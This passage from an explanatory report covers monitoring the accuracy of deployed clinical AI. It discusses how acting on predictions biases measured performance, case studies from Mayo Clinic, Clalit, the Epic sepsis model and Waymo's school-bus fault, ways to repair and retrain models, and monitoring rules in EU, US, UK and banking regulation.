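Even complete and prompt outcome data can misrepresent a system's accuracy if the system influences the outcomes. Suppose a system warns of dangerously low blood pressure, and 60 of every 100 patients it flags would have an episode without treatment, so its positive predictive value is 60%. Staff then start treating 80 of every 100 flagged patients, which prevents three quarters of the episodes those patients would have had. If the treated patients are typical of those flagged, 48 of them would have had an episode, but only 12 now do. Another 12 episodes occur among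 the 20 untreated patients. The records therefore show 24 episodes per 100 warnings, a positive predictive value of 24%.

| | Episodes without treatment, per 100 flagged | Flagged patients treated | Episodes recorded | Measured positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone acts on the warnings | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60% |
| Staff act on most warnings | 60 | 80 | 24 | 24% |
| The system gets worse and staff lose trust | 40 | 20 | 34 | 34% |

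In the second row, a monitor would probably give an alarm about a system that is working as intended. In the third row, the system has become less accurate and staff treat fewer patients, yet the measured value rises from 24% to 34%. Feng, Phillips and colleagues note that the more effective an AI system is, the faster its performance will appear to decline. The bias can also make a system's negative predictions look more reliable than they are, because doctors may treat the riskiest of the patients it did not flag, and fewer unflagged patients then have an episode.

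### Ways of correcting for treatment

One remedy is to count only untreated patients. In the table above, 12 of the 20 untreated patients in the second row have an episode, which gives the correct 60%, and 32 of the 80 in the third row do, which gives the correct 40%. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues show that this is valid under either of two assumptions:

- Among patients with the same score, and the same values of any other recorded factors that the monitor takes into account, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment.
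- Doctors may use unrecorded information, but the resulting bias stays constant over time.

Suppose doctors choose not to treat the flagged patients who look healthiest, so only 6 of the 20 untreated patients have an episode. The measured value is then 30% instead of 60%, which violates the first assumption. But if the 30-point gap stays constant, a fall in the measured value from 30% to 20% still reflects a real fall of ten points. The second assumption fails if doctors change how they decide, for example because they notice the system getting worse and rely more on their own judgment. In the worst case the researchers simulated, this reduced the chance of detecting the fall in accuracy by 30%.

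Neither assumption makes it safe to monitor accuracy or AUC over all untreated patients together, because high-risk patients are underrepresented among them. The monitor has to compare predictions with outcomes at each level of predicted risk, which requires some untreated patients at every level. When simulated doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, the monitor took much longer to detect a change that mainly affected high-risk patients. Their trust in the system caused little or no extra delay when the change affected low-risk patients as well.

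A second remedy is to give each untreated patient more weight. If a flagged patient who went untreated had a 20% chance of doing so, the monitor counts that patient five times, so the 12 episodes in the example stand for 60. Before monitoring begins, the hospital has to use the system for a period to learn how doctors choose treatments. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of going untreated, a condition called positivity. This condition is less likely to hold when the system is accurate, because doctors who trust it will treat almost everyone it flags.

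Randomisation removes the need to guess why doctors treated one patient and not another. A hospital could randomly choose which patients get the treatment, or hide the predictions for a few patients chosen at random. Statistically this is the best solution, but it is hard to justify withholding a warning that might save someone's life. Randomisation may be more acceptable when both options are ordinary, such as scheduling or not scheduling a follow-up appointment after a patient goes home.

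Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues compared these options for a system that predicts whether a patient will have to return to hospital within 30 days. They considered three things that a CUSUM chart could track, each with randomised and with ordinary data.

| What the chart tracks | Assumptions with ordinary data | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Overall predictive values | Recorded factors explain the choice of treatment; positivity | A subgroup can get worse without changing the overall values |
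| Predictive values in chosen subgroups | The same two | May miss a subgroup that nobody chose; needs more data at the start |
| Whether predicted risks are too extreme in any subgroup | Only that recorded factors explain the choice of treatment | Hard to interpret; may react to a fault present from the first day |

The first assumption is unnecessary with randomised data, but nobody can check it with ordinary data, because the doctors may have known things they did not record.

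In simulations, a naive chart that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect a change that affected everyone, partly because the measured positive predictive value had already fallen when doctors began using the system. In other situations, it was among the slowest. Of the charts that corrected for treatment, the one designed to detect overly extreme risks was consistently the best at detecting a change. Randomisation sped up detection when the change affected patients who received a follow-up appointment, but slowed it when the change affected those who did not. The researchers thought the third chart, used with ordinary data, was a reasonable choice for this system if the hospital first calibrates the model well. These results come from one invented setting with a sudden change, so another hospital would have to repeat the simulations with its own numbers.

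Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues also mention measuring the system's overall effect on patients. In the example, suppose 18 more episodes occur among the 900 patients without a warning. The total number of episodes then falls from 78 to 42 when staff act on the warnings, even though the measured positive predictive value drops. But better nursing or healthier patients could also reduce the total, so attributing the improvement to the system requires a comparison group. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that influence outcomes, describes a detector designed to distinguish changes in the data caused by the model from those with other causes. It also covers proposals to design models around patient outcomes from the start, which would fundamentally change how developers build them.

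### Which methods do hospitals use?

Few of these methods have much evidence from hospitals. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, searched for publications that described a specific way of monitoring clinical AI. They screened 13,329 records up to November 2023 and found 39 that qualified. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, another third were simulation studies, and only nine reported testing or using the method in clinical practice.

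Of the 39 publications, 27 used accuracy measures, mainly sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. Eleven used AUC, and only six tracked calibration. The publications gave few reasons for their choices, and Andersen and colleagues suspect these were based more on tradition than on evidence.

One publication, however, recommended dividing the positive predictive value by the condition's prevalence, so that a change in prevalence does not look like a change in the system. Most of the methods designed for monitoring AI appeared in only one publication each, and few had reached clinical practice. Newer work continues to propose established tools for new uses. Kundu (2025), for example, applies CUSUM charts to AI for detecting breast cancer.

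Subgroup monitoring was especially rare. Three publications described it, and one reported putting it into practice. Hospitals also had little official advice. Andersen and colleagues found a single guideline on specific methods. It contained little about which measures or statistical tests to use and seemed to rely on ground truth being freely available.

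## What has monitoring found in live use, and what was done about it?

Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, has published two detailed accounts of monitoring AI in daily use. Most of the reported problems were interruptions, such as scans that never reached an algorithm or a laboratory code that a system did not recognise. Neither account reports that monitoring caught a fall in accuracy.

### Missing scans and crashes at Mayo Clinic

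Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe 17 algorithms that Mayo developed for its own radiology departments. Most outline organs on scans, and the rest improve or combine images. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week. The team began systematic monitoring in spring 2024. It now gets each algorithm's run count in a weekly email and plots the counts on control charts.

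The count fell to zero for two algorithms. One maps nerve fibres in the brain from MRI scans. Software chooses which scans to send to it by reading a short description attached to each series, and the wording of that description had changed. Support staff ran the algorithm by hand on request until the team updated the routing rules. The other outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, and a change in the technical architecture had stopped scans from reaching it. Mayo already used an alternative model elsewhere, so it withdrew the old one.

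Neither problem would have been visible in the total number of runs, because an algorithm that measures body composition accounts for 78% of them, while the two idle algorithms normally account for 0.6% combined. Cook and colleagues do not say how long the two had been idle, but a weekly check should limit the delay in detection to about a week. Before 2024, the team often learned of missing results from radiologists who were waiting to finish a report.

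In another week, radiologists seemed to be reviewing far more body-composition results than usual. The extra reviews came from one new user, who wanted kidney stone measurements and was also clicking on the body-composition results in the same viewer. This mattered because reviewed results can go into the patient's record. The team explained the mistake to the user and revised its training materials.

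Repeated crashes in an algorithm that outlines the arteries of the neck and brain took longer to explain. When it failed, specialists had to do the work by hand, which raised the median turnaround from 19 minutes to 44. The specialists reported individual failures, but each case looked different. Monitoring showed that the monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, while the running average stayed below 5%. The team found the cause at the annual review, through an error analysis that compared failed scans with successful ones. Many failures came from new photon-counting CT scanners, which often produce large images and thin slices that the algorithm could not handle. Mayo now keeps such images away from the algorithm and has been developing a new model.

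None of these findings concerned accuracy. For three algorithms, Mayo keeps the outlines that specialists have corrected, which gives it a direct record of errors. For most of the others, it relies on staff to report bad results. No decline in accuracy was reported, which could mean that accuracy held up or that these checks would have missed a drop.

### Changed codes and test kits

Mayo's other account, *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024), describes the monitoring of Control Tower, a model that predicts which hospital patients need palliative care. Four data scientists took monthly turns checking it every Monday and Thursday. A check took five to ten minutes if nothing was wrong. Their screen compared the last two weeks of data with the training data for each of the model's 126 inputs, and showed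 the predicted probabilities and the number of predictions per day.

The team noticed a gradual fall in the number of blood tests for troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle. Doctors were still ordering the test, but the hospital had adopted a new laboratory code that was missing from the training data, so the model no longer received the results. The team fixed this by linking the new code to the old input. Its log records the repair in July 2021 but does not show when the fall began.

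The log lists 14 errors between August 2019 and May 2023, including server reboots, an expired certificate and delays in a database. Most needed no action beyond a warning that scores might be missing or out of date. While IT staff were furloughed during the pandemic, faults that they would normally have fixed the same day took up to a week to repair.

Faust and colleagues monitored the model's predicted probabilities but did not measure whether its predictions came true. They had planned to collect data on which patients received palliative care, but other work took priority. The average predicted probability rose by 0.005% a day, which they consider functionally small. If this means percentage points, the rise comes to about 3.7 points over two years, which is not obviously small for a model that scores most patients near zero. Without outcome data, nobody can tell whether patients had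 become sicker or the model had become less accurate.

In mid-2023, a drift monitor at Clalit Health Services in Israel flagged a shift in test results for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that damaged tissue releases (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025, *A global log for medical AI*). These results are one of 48 inputs to a model that predicts which chronically ill patients will need hospital care in the next year, so that nurses can contact them first. The shift came from a new test kit that Clalit had switched to in March. The model uses each patient's latest result, so the shift grew gradually as patients came in for new tests.

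Noori and colleagues then ran the model on past data with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the uncorrected values would have changed the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one percentage point for about 1%. The alarm was correct, but the change would have made little difference to most patients. The same shift in a more influential input could have done real damage and would have set off much the same alarm.

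### What detailed logs revealed

Noori and colleagues' main proposal is MedLog, a standard format for recording every use of a medical AI system, including its inputs, its output and, where possible, what happened next. They tried it in four places, and the records showed several faults that had probably been there from the first day.

In an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, MedLog recorded a system that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. Doctors had complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived. In the records for 212 admissions, 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour, when doctors are usually at the bedside anyway. These early alarms were about as common among patients who stayed stable as among those who later deteriorated. The hospital stopped sending doctors notifications during that hour.

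There was also a second fault, which no doctor had noticed. Among patients whose circulation would fail within eight hours, the average risk score was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned that doctors order tests when they are worried, so it gave lower scores to patients without a recent test. An earlier evaluation had found only a minor effect because it left out the times when measurements were missing. Noori and colleagues do not report a fix for this fault.

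The Bern team also used a CUSUM chart to track the gap in AUC between men and women. The chart briefly rose above its limit of 0.225, to 0.231. Noori and colleagues attributed this to the small number of patients in each 18-day period. They had also set the limit from only two such periods, so a false alarm was quite likely.

In New York, MedLog recorded 2.9 million predictions from a model that estimates whether patients will miss an appointment. The model's AUC was 0.646 overall and fell by up to 0.084 during severe weather. For evening appointments, the model predicted that 32% of patients would miss them, but 59% did. Evening appointments made up 0.07% of the predictions, so they had almost no effect on the average. The researchers found the gap by dividing the records by time of day, a type of subgroup test also used in audits.

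### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies health-record software, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside validation. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the validation found an AUC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Epic's own tests at three sites had found an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The company objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, which it said was necessary before live use.

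Later studies supported the researchers. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three of them, covering more than 900,000 cases, and got an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. One possible reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order these when they already suspect an infection, so the score could rise after they had recognised the problem.

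*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reports that Michigan had switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because changes in its patients during the pandemic were causing spurious alerts. Staff notice a surge in alerts quickly, but low sensitivity is much harder to notice because a missed case produces no alert. No published study measured it until three years after the model's release.

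In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area.

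| Test | Version | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | First | 0.63 | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, per visit | First | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues, per visit | Second, tuned | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, per stay | Second, untuned | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, per prediction | Second, untuned | 0.62 | 4% |

The second version did better than the first at all four health systems. But the definition of sepsis in this comparison required staff to have taken cultures and given antibiotics, so an alert could have contributed to the diagnosis it predicted by prompting staff to take those steps. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely.

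The last two rows describe the same model and the same patients. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. The per-stay test uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. It leaves out any earlier alerts for patients who later developed sepsis. The per-prediction test checks every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours. It found 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six in the per-stay test.

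Wong and colleagues' per-prediction AUCs were higher, between 0.75 and 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. Local tuning may explain part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also measured performance separately at each hour after admission and averaged the results, which leaves out any accuracy the model gains from sepsis being more common early in a stay. A hospital needs the per-prediction figures to estimate how many alerts its nurses will face.

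According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. The second version was better and had been available for about three years by then, so finding a fault and releasing a repair had not been enough to get every hospital to switch.

### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

Outsiders were also the first to notice a fault in Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several US cities. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed one of them driving around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation the next month. By late November, the Austin school district had used cameras on its buses to count 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start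 of the school year.

Waymo updated its software in November and in December filed a recall of just over 3,000 vehicles, with the update as the remedy. But the school district reported further incidents after the update, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry in January 2026.

Waymo's figures up to September 2025 showed about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Crash figures could not have revealed the fault, because illegally passing a bus without hitting anyone is not a crash. It was found because the bus cameras recorded the illegal passes themselves. The 19 incidents alone do not give an error rate, which would also require the number of stopped buses that the cars met.

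### How radiologists monitor AI day to day

Few hospitals have a team like Mayo's. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed ten radiologists in Europe and six in the United States between April and June 2024. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring any AI, mostly because their projects were still in early testing. The most common method was to compare the AI's answers on old cases with the radiologists' reports by hand. Only one radiologist described using software to extract the diagnoses from the reports.

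Some departments let radiologists flag errors, for example by saving the case to a shared folder or clicking a button to agree or disagree with the AI. Several interviewees said colleagues used these tools unevenly because reporting an error takes time and brings no reward. One said people tend to click when the AI is wrong but not when it is right. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of accuracy. If the system makes the same number of errors in January and June, but staff report half of them in January and only a quarter in June, the number of reports will fall by half.

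Lack of time was the most common complaint, and one radiologist had done the work unpaid. Another said that the vendor had not suggested any way to monitor its product, and that nobody had defined what counts as an adverse event for AI. Chow and colleagues chose participants with experience or interest in AI, so ordinary departments may well do less. The sample is small, but the findings fit an earlier survey they cite, in which 58% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

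### Choosing a repair

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the data supply | A code, file format or routing rule has changed | Does nothing if the patients or the disease have changed |
| Move the operating point | The system ranks cases well but misses too many or raises too many false alarms | Fewer mistakes of one kind mean more of the other |
| Recalibrate | The ranking is good but the probabilities are too high or too low | Leaves the ranking as it was |
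| Retrain | The inputs now relate to the outcome in a different way | Can introduce new errors |
| Roll back to the previous version | An update caused the fault | The old version may not suit current data |
| Withdraw | Nobody can make the system safe soon enough | Staff may have come to depend on it |

Guan and colleagues compare making a correction without knowing the cause to treating a patient without a diagnosis, and Faust and colleagues advise looking for faults in the data supply first. While a team investigates, users need to know whether they can rely on the system. Control Tower showed this with four coloured status levels. Yellow meant that scores might be out of date and staff should use them with caution, and red meant that staff should not use the tool until the team had fixed it.

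Changing the alert threshold is quick, but the right threshold differs between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second Epic model, Wong and colleagues needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital can also mute repeated alerts, but an early false alarm could then suppress a correct one a few hours later. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance.

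Recalibration changes the predicted probabilities without changing the model that produces them. A common method adjusts the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the old probability, $p'$ is the new one, and $a$ and $b$ come from recent cases with known outcomes. Suppose that a disease becomes twice as common, going from 10% of patients to 20%, and that nothing else changes. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so $a$ is ln 2.25, or about 0.81, and $b$ is 1. A patient whose old risk was 30% now has a risk of 49%.

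Recalibration is often enough. Guan and colleagues cite a study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which the ranking of patients stayed stable over nine years while calibration got worse. In other work they review, simple recalibration often performed as well as more complex updates, and only major shifts required full retraining. But recalibration gives two patients with the same old score the same new one, so it could not fix the invented hip system's fault with Paget's disease, where the system gives one group the wrong scores.

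Rolling back requires a hospital or vendor to keep the old version, its threshold and its data connections in working order. The hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study kept calculating the first model's scores in the background after switching to the second, which let them compare the two on the same patients. Control Tower's log records an unintended code change that caused errors in April 2023, the kind of fault that a rollback suits. A rollback would not have fixed the problem with Clalit's test kit, because the change was in the laboratory.

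Mayo withdrew its prostate algorithm easily because a replacement was already running. Withdrawing a system is harder when care depends on it. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both sepsis models silently, without sending alerts to staff, but the hospitals relied on the alerts and could not turn them off.

### Why retraining can cause new errors

Retraining a system that has become out of date can make a temporary fault permanent. Faust and colleagues give the example of a missing laboratory code. If the team had retrained Control Tower while the troponin results were missing, the model could have learned a false connection between missing results and the need for palliative care. This is one reason Faust and colleagues are cautious about models that retrain themselves automatically.

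A model can also lose abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training on recent cases adjusts the model to fit them, which can make it worse at a rare disease that is absent from the new data. One remedy is to mix older cases into each round of training. However, old cases can keep the model from adapting if the definition of a disease or the standard treatment has since changed.

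The hardest problem arises when a system has influenced the outcomes in its own training data. In the earlier example of low blood pressure, treatment cut the recorded episodes from 60 to 24 per 100 flagged patients. A model retrained on those records would estimate such patients' risk at 24%, which is accurate only if they are still treated early. If the threshold for a warning is 30%, the model would stop flagging them, staff would stop treating them early, and episodes would rise back to 60 per 100.

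Simulations suggest that this could happen in hospitals. *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (Belli, 2023) describes a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. It covered retraining a model after use, building a new model after another had been in use, and using two models at once. *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (ACP Internist, 2023) reports that models for predicting death and acute kidney injury could impair their own performance and that of other models. Acting on one model's predictions could therefore worsen another's performance, since preventing kidney injury also changes who dies.

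In another simulation that Guan and colleagues cite, repeated updates raised the number of false positives even when the AUC appeared stable. Retraining on the full history worked better than updating on recent data alone, probably because the history includes patients the model had not yet influenced. These simulations show how the damage can arise but not how often it does.

### Testing a new version on old failures

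A retrained model can have a better average and still bring back an old fault. Suppose a new version of the invented hip system makes 50 errors on the 1,000 x-rays instead of 55. It may have corrected 20 old errors and made 15 new ones, all of which could be in patients whom the old version served well. Comparing the two versions case by case would reveal this change, which can't be seen from their error rates.

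Software engineers use regression tests to check that faults they have fixed don't return in new versions. A hospital or developer can do the same with an AI system. Whenever an audit, a monitor or a user finds a failure, the team adds the case and its correct answer to a test set. Each new version must then handle every case in the set correctly before release. The hip system's set would include the fractures it missed in abnormal bones, and a Waymo car's would include recordings of the stopped buses.

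The developers must keep these cases out of the training data, or the new version may memorise them. They can still train on other cases of the same kind. The test set also needs ordinary cases, because a system that called every x-ray a fracture would pass a test made up only of missed fractures. And it needs many examples of each failure, because a few correct answers are weak evidence that the failure has been fixed.

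The same set is useful when the vendor controls the updates. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, given the same radiology exam questions several months apart, chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that may have been random variation, which a team can estimate by asking the questions several times on the same day. The set needs new labels when medical definitions change, as do the reference notes for a model judge. A system that passes may still fail on a new scanner.

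## What do the rules require in medicine, banking and road transport?

Laws and official guidance on AI in use call for monitoring more often than for error analysis, and they usually let the company or hospital choose the method. Medical device laws in Europe and the United States mainly bind the developer, while US banking guidance is written for banks that use models. Most schemes for hospitals are voluntary.

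### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies its main safety duties to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as credit scoring. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, normally its developer, to monitor it throughout its life. Under the amended text, as given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the provider must write a monitoring plan, actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The effort should be in proportion to the risk. A provider that already has a monitoring plan under medical-device law can add the new elements to it, and financial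 institutions have a similar choice for credit scoring.

Article 73 also requires serious incidents to be reported to national authorities. The European Commission issued a draft template for these reports in 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*).

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to do a form of error analysis by looking for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination. This can take sensitive data such as ethnicity, which the Adelaide auditors did not have. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, allows hospitals and other users to process such data for this purpose too, but only if other data would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The amendment does not require users to run these tests.

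The same amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The amendment also made the planned template for monitoring plans voluntary instead of binding, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish it.

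The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 72, so Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the monitoring and incident-reporting duties as applicable since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk and the requirements that a provider's monitoring is supposed to check. Until those apply, Article 72 has little or no practical effect.

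Systems already on the market when the requirements take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the exemption extends to new copies of the same model. The only exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption is poorly suited to AI systems because they can become less accurate without a design change. For example, a private hospital could buy an exempt system in 2029 and replace its scanners in 2030, and the system could then become less accurate but remain exempt. The gap is smaller for medical AI because EU device law also requires monitoring.

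According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, the Commission proposed in December 2025 to exempt medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements while keeping the power to add specific rules later. The 2026 amendment has already made a similar change for machinery. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position on the proposal in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the EU.

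### AI devices in the United States

A developer normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a significant change to an authorised AI device. It can instead get future changes approved in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. Once the plan is approved, the developer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

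The changes have to stay within the device's intended use. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) gives the example of a system that helps clinicians assess skin lesions. A plan could let the developer add new smartphone cameras after testing them, but selling a version directly to patients would require a new application.

A change control plan can also use error analysis. The developer of the invented hip system could plan to retrain it every year and require each new version to reach a set sensitivity both overall and on abnormal bones. The developer could not use the plan to release a version that failed either test.

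Without a plan, developers mostly use a route called 510(k), in which they show that the new version is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Small differences between successive versions may add up until the latest differs greatly from the first. Price uses the established term "predicate creep" for this problem.

Neither route covers changes around the device, such as a new scanner or a different mix of patients. Section 522 of the main US law on drugs and devices lets the FDA order a manufacturer to collect data on a device in use, but the FDA has acknowledged that its authority and resources for this are limited.

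On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It wanted practical methods for detecting changes in inputs and outputs and for managing a decline in performance (Newberger 2025, *Request for Comments*). It also asked how to combine human and automated monitoring and how to use clinical outcomes when updating a model. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025.

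On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which includes systems that write text. The paper covers postmarket monitoring, among other topics, and rates risk on two scales: how independently the device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports that structure but warns that poorly judged rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments with widely varying advice.

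The FDA also included AI in its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). In December 2026, Yesil (2026, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*) reported that the FDA had contracted ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, to develop a surveillance system for AI devices. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,600 such devices. These steps could lead to new duties, but a request for comment, a discussion paper and a contract do not oblige any manufacturer to measure its system's accuracy in live use.

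### What adverse-event reports and recalls reveal

US law requires manufacturers and importers of medical devices to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices cause, and malfunctions that would probably cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. Individual clinicians and patients don't have to report any of these. The reports go into an FDA database called MAUDE.

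Suppose the invented hip system misses a fracture in one Paget's patient at each of five hospitals. If staff notice the misses and serious injuries follow, the FDA receives five separate reports. The reports don't show how many Paget's patients the system assessed correctly, so nobody can calculate an error rate. The FDA also receives no report of an injury that staff don't connect with the AI.

The published studies suggest that most problems never reach the database. Price cites Boris Babic and colleagues, who examined reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and found that 98% concerned five devices. Most reports described the problem only as a "malfunction", and many lacked basic details such as the date or place of the event. It is hard to believe that hundreds of other products had almost no reportable problems, even if those five were used more or failed more often.

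Manufacturers submit almost 97% of reports on medical devices of all kinds, and people reporting voluntarily submit 0.7%. Price also cites Alexander Everhart and colleagues, who found that almost a third of reports arrive late, many by more than six months. A developer can release several versions of an AI system in that time.

Another study that Price cites, by David Lyell and colleagues, found that most reports on AI devices concerned technical problems, but that problems with how people used the device were four times as likely to involve harm. The reporting rules may exaggerate this difference. A manufacturer has to report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody was hurt, whereas a user's mistake may go unreported unless it injures someone. The result still supports monitoring what staff do with a system's output as well as the output itself.

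Recalls also show how AI systems fail. A recall can be a software update, as Waymo's was. Branden Lee and colleagues found that 43.4% of recalls of AI medical devices came within a year of authorisation. Common reasons included software faults, poor fit with clinical work, and performance worse than the developer had shown beforehand.

Early recalls suggest that many of these faults were present from the start, when a better audit might have found them. But the figure partly reflects how new the devices are, since a device authorised a year before a study ends can only have had early recalls. Recalls also exclude undiscovered faults, and slow losses of accuracy are among the hardest to notice.

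Authorisation does not guarantee that subgroup results are available either. Daniel Windecker and colleagues studied 903 authorised devices and found that fewer than a third had published results by sex and fewer than a quarter by age. Some developers may have run these tests without publishing the results, but then a hospital choosing a product cannot see them.

### Device rules in Great Britain and voluntary schemes for hospitals

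In Great Britain, new regulations on post-market surveillance have applied since 16 June 2025 to medical devices in general, including software that counts as a device. The manufacturer must follow a surveillance plan throughout the device's life and report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. The usual deadline for reports is 15 days, but it is shorter for deaths and serious threats to public health.

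Manufacturers must also report a significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents. This duty is closer to continuous monitoring than a duty to report single events is, because manufacturers must compare rates over time, but it still depends on someone noticing the incidents.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance recommends that hospitals assess AI tools for risk and bias, monitor their quality after deployment, and share safety events confidentially so that others can learn from them. These recommendations cover both error analysis and monitoring. The Coalition had earlier proposed a nationwide network of laboratories that would test AI models before use and continue to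 check them in different settings.

Radiology has more specific schemes. Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, describe three from the American College of Radiology (ACR). AI-LAB lets a department test models on its own images before using them. ARCH-AI (ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI) is a quality-assurance programme that covers buying, deploying, using and monitoring imaging AI. Assess-AI is a registry that tracks how algorithms perform in practice. A registry could also pool cases from rare subgroups. Awais and Rehman do not say how many departments take part.

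### Banking

US banks have had detailed guidance on checking their models since April 2011, when regulators issued a document known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 they replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new document keeps the three main parts of model validation:

- conceptual soundness: whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense;
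- outcomes analysis: how the model's outputs compare with what actually happened;
- ongoing monitoring: whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

Suppose a model predicts that 300 of 10,000 borrowers will default, and 420 do. Outcomes analysis would reveal the gap, and the bank would consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. The guidance also mentions outlier analysis, a form of error analysis that studies unusually large errors. It doesn't prescribe any particular test, so a bank could follow it without looking at subgroups such as first-time borrowers.

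Validation normally comes before a model's first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the guidance suggests limiting the model's use or watching its performance more closely. The people who challenge a model should have enough expertise and independence to find its faults, and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. Banks should also consider how models could fail together. For example, one error in income data could affect every model that uses the data.

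How much effort a bank puts into checking a model depends on how important the model is. A model that supports large loan portfolios calls for rigorous checks. For a minor model, the bank may only need to keep a record of it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it important.

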